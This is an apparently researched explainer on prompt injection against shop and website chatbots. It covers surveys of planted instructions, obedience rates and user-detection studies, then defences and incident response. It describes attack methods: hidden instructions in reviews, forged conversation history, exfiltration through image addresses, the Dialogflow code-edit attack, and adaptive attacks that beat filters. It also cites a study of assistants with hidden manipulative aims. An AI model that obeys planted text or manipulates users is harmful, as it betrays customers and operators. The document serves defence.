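Both companies write that attackers are "actively" weaponizing planted instructions. That is true of the scam page, but Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker intended, because it can rarely see what happened next. It therefore rates a hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database as critical, even if no system ever obeys it. Google found similar commands and thought they were unlikely to succeed.

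Counting pages can also make a technique look more common than it is. Sewani calls hidden text that directs users to a particular site one of the most widespread techniques. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 copies of an instruction like that, but all were on one host.

### Did any assistant obey?

None of the four reports documents a deployed assistant that followed a planted instruction. Unit 42 also knows of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker in use. The press sometimes claimed more. AI News (2026) wrote that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents and attributed this to Google, which had described only attempts.

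Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different instructions from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, to test whether the models would follow the instructions. Each model received every page in four forms, from plain text to the server's complete response, and the researchers read all 5,200 answers.

The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest for plain text, at 3.9% overall and 8% for small models. With the markup left in, models could often identify the instruction as coming from a hidden part of the page, and the rate fell to about 1%. Part of that drop came from models that gave no usable answer, because some long pages exceeded smaller models' input limits. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

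Website assistants usually get the riskier form because their plug-ins' crawlers strip out the markup. Someone targeting a particular shop could also have a much higher success rate than 3.9%. Most instructions on the open web are addressed to any AI system that reads them, whereas the comment that Kaya and colleagues wrote for their test shop succeeded in up to 41% of runs.

### No confirmed victim in the chat window

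None of the four surveys contains a case in which an outsider turned a company's assistant against the customer using it and an investigation confirmed that the customer came to harm. Such a case would be the clearest proof of a hijacking problem. At Bunq and Lenovo, the researchers played both the attacker and the victim. Microsoft counted the companies that were planting memories in people's assistants, but not the people affected.

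The cases with confirmed victims involved other kinds of attack. The Instagram thieves chatted with Meta's assistant themselves while the account owners were absent, and the criminals who stole from Drift's customers copied the chatbot's access codes without changing its answers.

This evidence therefore contains no confirmed case of an embedded assistant being turned against its own user, though one may be documented elsewhere. Either such attacks are rare or they go unrecorded. A hijack gets recorded only if the customer notices it or the operator finds it afterwards.

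### What users notice

A customer whose assistant has been hijacked sees a fluent answer in the usual window, often to the question they asked. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how many people would notice something wrong. Its 303 participants did everyday tasks with an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly compromised. The nine scenarios covered areas such as hiring, healthcare and software development. In one, participants had to choose the best job candidate with help from an assistant that had read a hidden note in a résumé. The researchers presented the tasks as ordinary so that participants would not be looking for an attack.

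Only 8.6% of participants (about 26 people) noticed the attack, and 2.7% (about 8) identified it correctly. Yet three-quarters had felt confident they could recognise the risks of AI, and 97% said they trusted AI agents.

Technical knowledge did not reliably help. In some scenarios, IT specialists were more likely to be deceived than others, apparently because they checked that the assistant was working properly and paid less attention to what it told them. Security warnings often made people trust the assistant more, because they took the warnings as a sign of openness. People who habitually questioned what they were told did better.

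*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared a neutral assistant with two that had hidden manipulative aims. In financial tasks, 87% and 79% of participants rated the manipulative assistants as helpful, against 98% for the neutral one. The researchers did not ask directly about hidden motives, but 13% and 29% of those who used the manipulative assistants mentioned signs of them, while nobody who used the neutral assistant did.

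When the conversation was about emotional matters, only 8% and 10% mentioned such signs. So did 2.5% of those with the neutral assistant, which had no hidden aims, and the differences between the three groups could easily be due to chance. More people may have had suspicions without mentioning them. Still, an assistant that pushes someone towards a purchase seems easier to catch than one that offers sympathy.

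The assistant in this second study was designed to manipulate users, whereas a hijacked assistant normally works properly until it reads the planted text. That could make a hijack harder to spot, because the customer may have had good answers from the same assistant for months. But people may be more careful with their own bank accounts than with a task in an experiment. Neither study tested a shop's chat window, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what customers would notice there.

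### What the operator's records leave out

A customer who suspects something may complain to the shop, which can then look up the conversation. In most of the plug-ins that Kaya and colleagues examined, the shop would find the customer's question and the assistant's answer, but not the review that the assistant read before answering.

Of the 15 plug-ins that insert text from the site's pages, only two displayed that text in the operator's dashboard. With five others, it appeared in the model provider's logs, where an operator could find it by signing in with the account that pays for the model. With the remaining eight, the operator could see the text in neither place.

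In April 2025, the two plug-ins that displayed the text were on about 1,050 sites, and the eight that left no such record were on about 11,200. Some of those sites had no working chatbot, and some operators may not have switched on the crawler. Even so, an operator would usually have had no way to find out what the assistant had read.

The dashboards left out forged messages too, and none of the eight vulnerable plug-ins warned operators about them before Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw.

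To someone who hasn't seen the planted text, a hijack looks like an ordinary mistake. Language models sometimes invent things, as Air Canada's chatbot did with its refund rule. Suppose the bottle shop's assistant gives a customer the wrong phone number for refunds. The owner will probably assume the model made it up, apologise and perhaps add the right number to the system prompt. If the owner asks the same question to check, the assistant may answer correctly, because models don't follow a planted instruction every time. The review containing the instruction stays on the page, and the shop records the hijack as a chatbot error.

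### Traces an attacker can erase

Someone who controls the platform behind an assistant can also remove evidence. In the Rogue Agent attack on Google's Dialogflow, the settings page looked unchanged once the attacker had restored the original Code Block. According to Varonis, Google's logging service did not record the change to the shared file or what the altered program did.

Some evidence could survive. A company could check its log for playbook edits made from an unusual location, at a strange hour or by an employee who rarely makes them. Varonis also suggests searching failed requests for error messages, since the attacker's code might have crashed. But the record of an edit would not show what the code had done, and a malicious employee who edits playbooks every week, or a thief using that employee's account at a normal hour, would hardly stand out.

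Varonis's statement that it knows of no real attack would be more reassuring if the attack had been easy to detect.

### Rare or unrecorded?

Hijacks of website assistants are probably still uncommon. Only 220 planted instructions in more than a billion pages came from visitors' comments. Google points out that criminals consider whether an attack is worthwhile, and that compromised AI systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. Until 2025, most website chatbots could only write text, so a criminal who wanted money had easier ways to get it. Google expects this to change as AI systems become more capable and attackers automate their work.

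But the 220 comments are a minimum, because the searches would have missed many attacks. They looked for well-known phrases, and the transfer description that got past Bunq's filters contained none. Common Crawl doesn't cover bank transfers, emails or support tickets, and it leaves out most pages that require a login. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that customer service assistants often work in these places. A website can also show a hostile instruction only to certain AI systems and a harmless page to everyone else, including the crawler.

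A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the lack of confirmed victims proves. Suppose that 2.7% of victims recognise the attack, as in the study by Li and colleagues, and that one in ten of those gets the company to confirm it publicly. The second figure is a guess, and probably a generous one given the state of the logs. Each hijack then has a 0.27% chance of becoming known. If the cases are independent, the chance that $n$ hijacks all stay unknown is

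$$(1-0.0027)^n.$$

The chance of there being no confirmed case is about 76% for 100 hijacks and about 7% for 1,000. On these assumptions, the lack of a confirmed case fits well with a hundred hijacks but poorly with several thousand. If only one in a hundred victims who recognised the attack got it confirmed, even 1,000 hijacks would probably produce no confirmed case.

The chance of discovery also depends on what the victim loses. People who are locked out of an account or find money missing will look for the cause, even if they didn't suspect the chatbot at the time. A customer who buys a competitor's bottle on the assistant's advice, or whose order number ends up on a stranger's server, may never notice anything to complain about.

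## What a site owner can do

Customers rarely notice a hijacked assistant, so a shop cannot count on complaints to warn it. It has to make attacks harder and limit the damage when one succeeds. It can do this at each point a message passes through: the text the assistant reads, the conversation record, the model, the tools and the answer on the customer's screen.

Some defences are rules in ordinary software, which work the same way every time. Others depend on a language model's judgement and only make an attack less likely to succeed. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers on the centre's blog to focus on software rules that limit what the system can do. He writes that if a company can't accept the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

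### Keep strangers' text out, or label it

The bottle shop's simplest option is to turn off the crawler and upload its own product descriptions and answers to common questions, so that instructions in a review never enter the model's context. Someone then has to update these documents whenever a price or a returns rule changes.

A shop that wants to keep the crawler can make it skip the reviews. Kaya and colleagues wrote UGCBuster, a program that finds them. A web page's code is arranged like a tree, so the block that holds all the reviews contains a smaller block for each one. UGCBuster groups the text by its position in this tree and uses a language model to identify groups that look like visitors' writing, based on signs such as usernames, dates and question-and-answer threads. It then lists the blocks for the shop to leave out, with evidence for each.

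The researchers checked the results by hand on three pages from each of 10 online shops, some with outdated or irregular code. UGCBuster found the right blocks every time and wrongly marked one other block. It cost about $0.05 a page, so the 35 pages of their test shop would cost $1.75. Ten shops is a small sample, since a program that failed on one site in four would still have about a 6% chance of getting through all ten without a miss. The model also has to read the comments to classify them, and the researchers didn't test it on comments written to pass as the shop's own text.

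Leaving out reviews makes the assistant less useful, because customers ask what other buyers thought. It also doesn't prevent attacks through order notes, support tickets or emails. Vissers and Van hamme recommend giving the model only the fields it needs to answer the question. For example, a bank's assistant can add up a month's spending without reading what strangers wrote in the transfer descriptions.

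Checking what the assistant reads can also protect customers' privacy. Kaya and colleagues found live chatbots that gave out email addresses and details of past customer service conversations. The plug-ins had no built-in way to remove such information, so site owners have to do it themselves.

If the assistant must read reviews, the plug-in should insert them under the tool role, the safest label in the bottle shop tests. An operator usually can't change the label, so it's worth asking which one a plug-in uses before choosing it.

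Some companies sell filters that look for injections in incoming text. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their product reduces it.

### Keep the conversation record out of visitors' hands

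To prevent history forging, a plug-in can store the conversation on its server or with the model provider, and accept only the new question from the browser. If it has to keep the record in the browser, it can sign each message, which Kaya and colleagues also suggest. One way is for the server to keep a secret key $k$ and use it to compute a tag for message number $i$:

$$t_i=\mathrm{MAC}_k(c,\,i,\,r_i,\,m_i)$$

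Here $c$ identifies the conversation, $r_i$ is the message's role and $m_i$ is its text. MAC stands for message authentication code, a function that nobody can compute without the key. The browser sends the tag back with the message, and the server recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the tags differ. Because the tag covers the role, a visitor can't relabel his own message as the operator's. Including $c$ and the message number prevents him from copying in a genuine message from another chat or changing the order.

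Either method stops forged messages whatever model the shop uses, but not attacks that also work as ordinary user messages. The attack on the notification tool worked that way with Google's models.

The server must also check that a conversation belongs to the person asking for it, and that any WebSocket connection comes from the shop's own site. If the assistant accepts links with pre-filled questions, it should wait for the customer to press "send" and should not save anything from those questions to its memory.

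### How well current models resist

Model providers publish the results of injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July. These figures, in the first four rows of the table, show how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in a test by the security company Gray Swan. The other figures come from separate tests by OpenAI and Anthropic.

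| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 43.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect injections, average per attempt | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 controlling a browser | Anthropic's, without extra safeguards | 31.5% |
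| Claude Opus 4.8 controlling a browser | Anthropic's, with extra safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 controlling a browser | Anthropic's, 129 scenarios | 0% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) puts the model's resistance to indirect injections at 99.79%, up from 96.23%. The 0.21% in the table is the share of injections the model did not resist. OpenAI measured single attempts by its own attacking program, while Gray Swan's test allowed 15 attempts, so the results don't show that Astra is ten times as safe as Opus 5.

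Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older Anthropic model. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, those last two figures would have been 38% and over 99%. The lower results suggest that the model resisted in some situations however often the attacker tried, and failed quickly in others.

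Software around the model also helps. VentureBeat reports the two Opus 4.8 results in the table, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the zero for Opus 5. In an earlier test of Anthropic's Chrome extension, improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, according to Anthropic, while the previous safeguards had cut it only to 7.6%. A shop whose chatbot uses the same model doesn't necessarily get the safeguards from Anthropic's browser products.

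The shop's assistant may not run one of the best models. Luna, a less capable version of GPT-5.6 than Sol, failed more than twice as often as Sol did. Tests of attacks typed into a chat can also understate the risk. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, as a planted review does.

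Operators should find out which model their plug-in uses and, if they can, choose one that resists hijacking. Even with a resistant model, a malicious review as effective as OpenAI's test attacks would hijack about two in every 1,000 conversations that retrieved it.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

A low attack success rate in a published test may only show that the test used familiar attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence. In the automated versions, a program wrote attacks, scored them, and used the results to write better ones. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the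 defences.

Two of the defences changed only the prompt. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with markers, much like the tags in the bottle shop experiment. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step the assistant had to complete before doing what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request did not help.

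Training on known attacks did no better. The success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, rose from 2% to 96% once the attacker adapted. Three of the four filters tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the best, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of tasks, the human attackers together beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

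These tests gave a lot of help to the attackers, who had plenty of computing power, and the program attacking the filters could see each filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could beat a defence, not how much work it would take. Someone posting reviews on a bottle shop's website has less information, though he can ask the assistant questions and rewrite the review if the attack fails.

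The defences also predate Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and some of the progress in these newer models may hold up better. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training protected models meaningfully only when it kept generating new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack it used. OpenAI trained Astra in a similar way, with an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses. But OpenAI's own test used the same family of automated attackers, so the 0.21% is weaker evidence of how well Astra would resist a person with a new idea.

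Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one limited part of a defence because they are easy to add and block some simple attacks. But a shop shouldn't give its assistant more authority just because it has bought a filter.

### Check permissions in ordinary code

David C suggests designing for the worst case, in which an attacker can use any tool the model can call. The bottle shop would then have to build its order lookup so that a stranger could do very little with it.

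The software, not the model, should identify the customer from their login. When the model looks up order 4417, the software should search only that customer's orders, so a stranger who types the number gets nothing, however persuasively he asks. Account recovery can follow a similar rule, with the software sending reset codes only to the address already on file.

The shop should also give each tool only the access it needs. The parcel lookup needs to return a delivery date, not the customer's full record. It only needs to read the database, so it shouldn't have permission to change anything.

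Kaya and colleagues tested a measure that takes less effort: having a language model strengthen the written instructions for each tool. The model added a general rule to ignore any text that told the assistant to use the tool or change its inputs, along with rules for particular tools, such as using only the listed channel and topics for notifications. Attack success rates fell by 40–75%. With the hardened prompt alone, user messages had hijacked the notification tool in about 38% of runs, so a similar reduction would bring that to roughly 10–23%.

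Ordinary code could have enforced the notification rule completely. If the software had fixed the channel and accepted only topics from a short list, the tool could not have posted a malicious link where the whole company would see it.

Ordinary code can have mistakes too. Meta blamed the Instagram thefts on a missing check that two email addresses matched. But a developer can test for this mistake before launch by requesting a code for the wrong address.

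This approach works best for actions with a clear rule, such as "customers may see only their own orders". If an action can't be undone, the shop can also ask the customer to confirm it on an ordinary page outside the chat.

### Separate reading from acting

David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Once the bottle shop's assistant has read a review, it should be able to do only what the reviewer could, which doesn't include looking up other people's orders.

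*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* similarly recommends that once an assistant has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

A site owner can have the assistant choose its actions before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to email them a summary of a bottle's reviews. Using only that request, the model plans to fetch the reviews, summarise them and email the summary to the customer. Ordinary software then carries out the plan. A planted instruction may distort the summary, but it can't add a step or change who gets the email.

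*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich that follows this approach. A model writes the plan as a small program, and the software that runs it tracks where each piece of data came from. Before calling a tool, the software checks whether the data may be sent to that tool. David C calls the paper one of the first major publications on reducing prompt injection through design.

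A site owner can also have a second model, with no tools or customer data, read the reviews. It answers in a fixed form, such as the number of people who mention a leak, and the model that can use tools receives only that number. If the second model could reply in free text, it might copy the planted instruction into its answer and pass it to the model with tools.

These designs make the assistant less flexible. With a fixed plan, it can't act on something unexpected in a review, such as by looking up a replacement lid that the review mentions. If it receives only the number of leaks, it can't tell a customer whether the bottle leaked in a rucksack or a dishwasher. The extra model calls also cost money and slow down replies. *Design Patterns* accepts such limits on the grounds that general-purpose assistants probably can't be made reliably safe with current models. A shop gives up less than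 the maker of a general assistant would, since its customers mostly ask about products and orders.

Separation doesn't stop false information. Ten fake reviews about leaks would change the count, even though none of them could make the assistant send an email.

### Clean the answer before anyone sees it

The chat window should treat everything the model writes as text and apply only the formatting the shop has chosen, such as bold type and lists. The staff console, file viewer and emailed transcripts need the same rule, because Lenovo's flaw put employees at risk when they opened the chat later.

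The chat software can remove every link that isn't on a list of the shop's own pages. Listing particular pages is safer than listing a whole domain, because some trusted addresses forward visitors elsewhere, as the Bing links did in ChatGPT. Images should come only from the shop's server. The site can also send browsers a content security policy, which lists the servers that may supply images and code, as a second barrier in case the chat software lets something through.

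These rules don't cover a false phone number in plain text. The shop's software could check each answer for phone numbers and email addresses and remove any that don't belong to the shop. This would catch a fake refund line, unless the attacker got the assistant to spell the number out in words. It wouldn't catch a false claim that the returns period had ended.

### Limit what the platform can reach

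All of these controls can fail if an intruder gets into the system that runs them. The operator should give few people edit rights and require two-factor authentication for all of them. In services like Dialogflow, permission to edit an assistant can include permission to run code, so the operator should guard it as carefully as access to the site's server. An agency with several clients should keep each client's assistants in a separate project.

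The operator should also check what each supplier's token allows. A chatbot that records new sales enquiries may need to create a contact in the customer database, but it does not need to export every support case. Narrower permissions would have limited what the thief who took Drift's tokens could steal with them. The operator should cancel tokens it no longer uses and keep a list of the rest, with instructions for cancelling them quickly.

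The model provider's key belongs on the server, with a spending limit on the account. The shop can also leave the supplier's chat code off its login and payment pages, so that someone who breaks into the supplier's systems can't use the code to record passwords or card numbers there. These steps reduce what an intruder can take from the shop's customers, but they don't prevent a break-in at the supplier.

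### A shop assistant that reads reviews and sends emails

Suppose the bottle shop wants its assistant to email customers. In the first version, the model chooses the recipient and writes the whole message. It can also look up the orders of any customer who has logged in.

A criminal posts a review telling the assistant to send him the customer's latest order and to email the customer a link to a fake payment page. The attack works only if the model reads the review, follows its instructions and calls the email tool, and the shop can intervene at each step.

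If the crawler skips reviews, the attack fails. If the shop keeps them, the tool label and a resistant model make the attack less likely to succeed. Even if the model obeys, the order details can't reach the criminal by email if the email tool has no recipient field and always uses the address on the logged-in customer's account.

The fake payment page requires another control, because that email goes to the rightful customer. The shop can allow only a few fixed messages, such as an order update or a returns form, and let the model choose between them. The criminal can still make the assistant send the customer a genuine order update they didn't ask for, but a limit of one email per conversation would keep this from becoming a nuisance. The drawback is that the customer can no longer ask for an emailed summary in the assistant's own words.

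The same controls work differently against other attacks on this shop:

| Attack | What stops it | What does not help |
|---|---|---|
| A review makes the assistant email an order to a stranger | Leaving out reviews; a recipient fixed by the software | Keeping the history on the server |
| A visitor forges a system message to send phishing to a stranger | Keeping the history on the server stops the forgery; a fixed recipient stops the email | Leaving out reviews |
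| A visitor types another customer's order number | Checking that the order belongs to the login | A model that resists injections |
| A review gives a false returns address | Leaving out reviews | A fixed recipient |
| A review hides an order number in an image's address | Leaving out reviews; blocking images from other servers | A fixed recipient |
| An intruder copies the supplier's token for the order system | Cancelling the token; narrow permissions limit the loss | Any control on prompts or answers |

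A small shop may have nobody who can build these checks. It can still exclude reviews and leave the email tool off. This prevents the most serious attacks, and customers can manage without the lost feature.

### When an attack gets through

The shop needs records to investigate a hijacking. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model receives and writes, along with its tool calls. Repeated failed tool calls can reveal an attacker who is still refining the attack. Many plug-ins log too little for this, so the shop should check what its plug-in records before an incident. Full logs also contain customers' private messages, so the shop should limit who can read them and delete them after a set time.

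If the shop finds a hijack, it can work in this order:

1. *Turn off the tools.* If the assistant may still be giving customers harmful answers, turn off the chat window too.
2. *Save the evidence.* Copy the planted text, the conversations and the assistant's settings before changing anything.
3. *Cancel tokens and keys.* Include every service the assistant could reach, and sign out staff who may have opened an infected chat. The Drift thief had taken tokens for more than one service.
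4. *Remove the planted text.* Delete it from the page, from the assistant's stored copy and from any saved memories.
5. *Test the repair.* Ask the question that triggered the attack many times, because one good answer proves little. If the assistant had been failing one time in 20, it would take 59 good answers in a row to be about 95% sure of catching a repair that had not worked.
6. *Find the people affected.* Search the conversations since the text first appeared. If the logs don't show what the assistant read, start with everyone who asked about that product.
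7. *Warn them.* Use email or a notice on the account page, not the assistant. Describe the false message and tell customers what to do, such as changing a password or calling their bank.

If personal data has leaked, the shop may also have a legal duty to tell a regulator.

An attack through an account or a supplier may affect people who never used the chat. After the Instagram thefts, for example, Meta had to look through its password reset and login records. The shop should also check which orders and accounts the assistant's tools accessed or changed.

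### Who has to make the repairs

The operator decides what the assistant reads, which tools it has and who can edit it. If the assistant runs on a hosted plug-in, only the plug-in provider can move the conversation record to the server, change the label on retrieved text or add missing logs. Model providers can train their models to resist injections, but this works best when the plug-in labels retrieved text correctly.

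Kaya and colleagues told eight plug-in makers about the history forging flaws, and four replied within three days.

| Flaw | Makers' response |
|---|---|
| History forging, eight plug-ins | One fixed it by December 2024; one added a warning to its logs; six had not fixed it when the study came out |
| Planted content, the two most popular plug-ins | Neither fixed it |
| System prompt visible in the browser, one plug-in | Fixed promptly |
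| Model provider's key visible in the browser, one plug-in | Partly fixed, even after a second reminder |

The maker that promptly hid its system prompt also replied quickly to the report on history forging, but did not fix that flaw.

The maker of the most popular plug-in did the most. It moved message handling to its server and introduced stricter system prompts that forbid coding, but its default tool instructions remained weak. Kaya and colleagues think the coding ban was probably a response to abuse that the plug-in's users had reported, which suggests that operators who report abuse can get a plug-in changed.

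Before choosing a plug-in, an operator can ask its maker:

- Does the server store the conversation, or at least verify it?
- Under which role does the software insert text from web pages?
- Can the crawler skip reviews and comments?
- Do the logs show everything the model read?
- Does the software check permissions before it runs a tool?

Many small operators won't know to ask their supplier about protection. Most operators keep their supplier's stock system prompt with few changes, so most sites probably get whatever protection the supplier turns on by default. David C notes that SQL injection became rare only after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults. Plug-in makers could start by having their crawlers skip reviews unless the operator chooses to include them.
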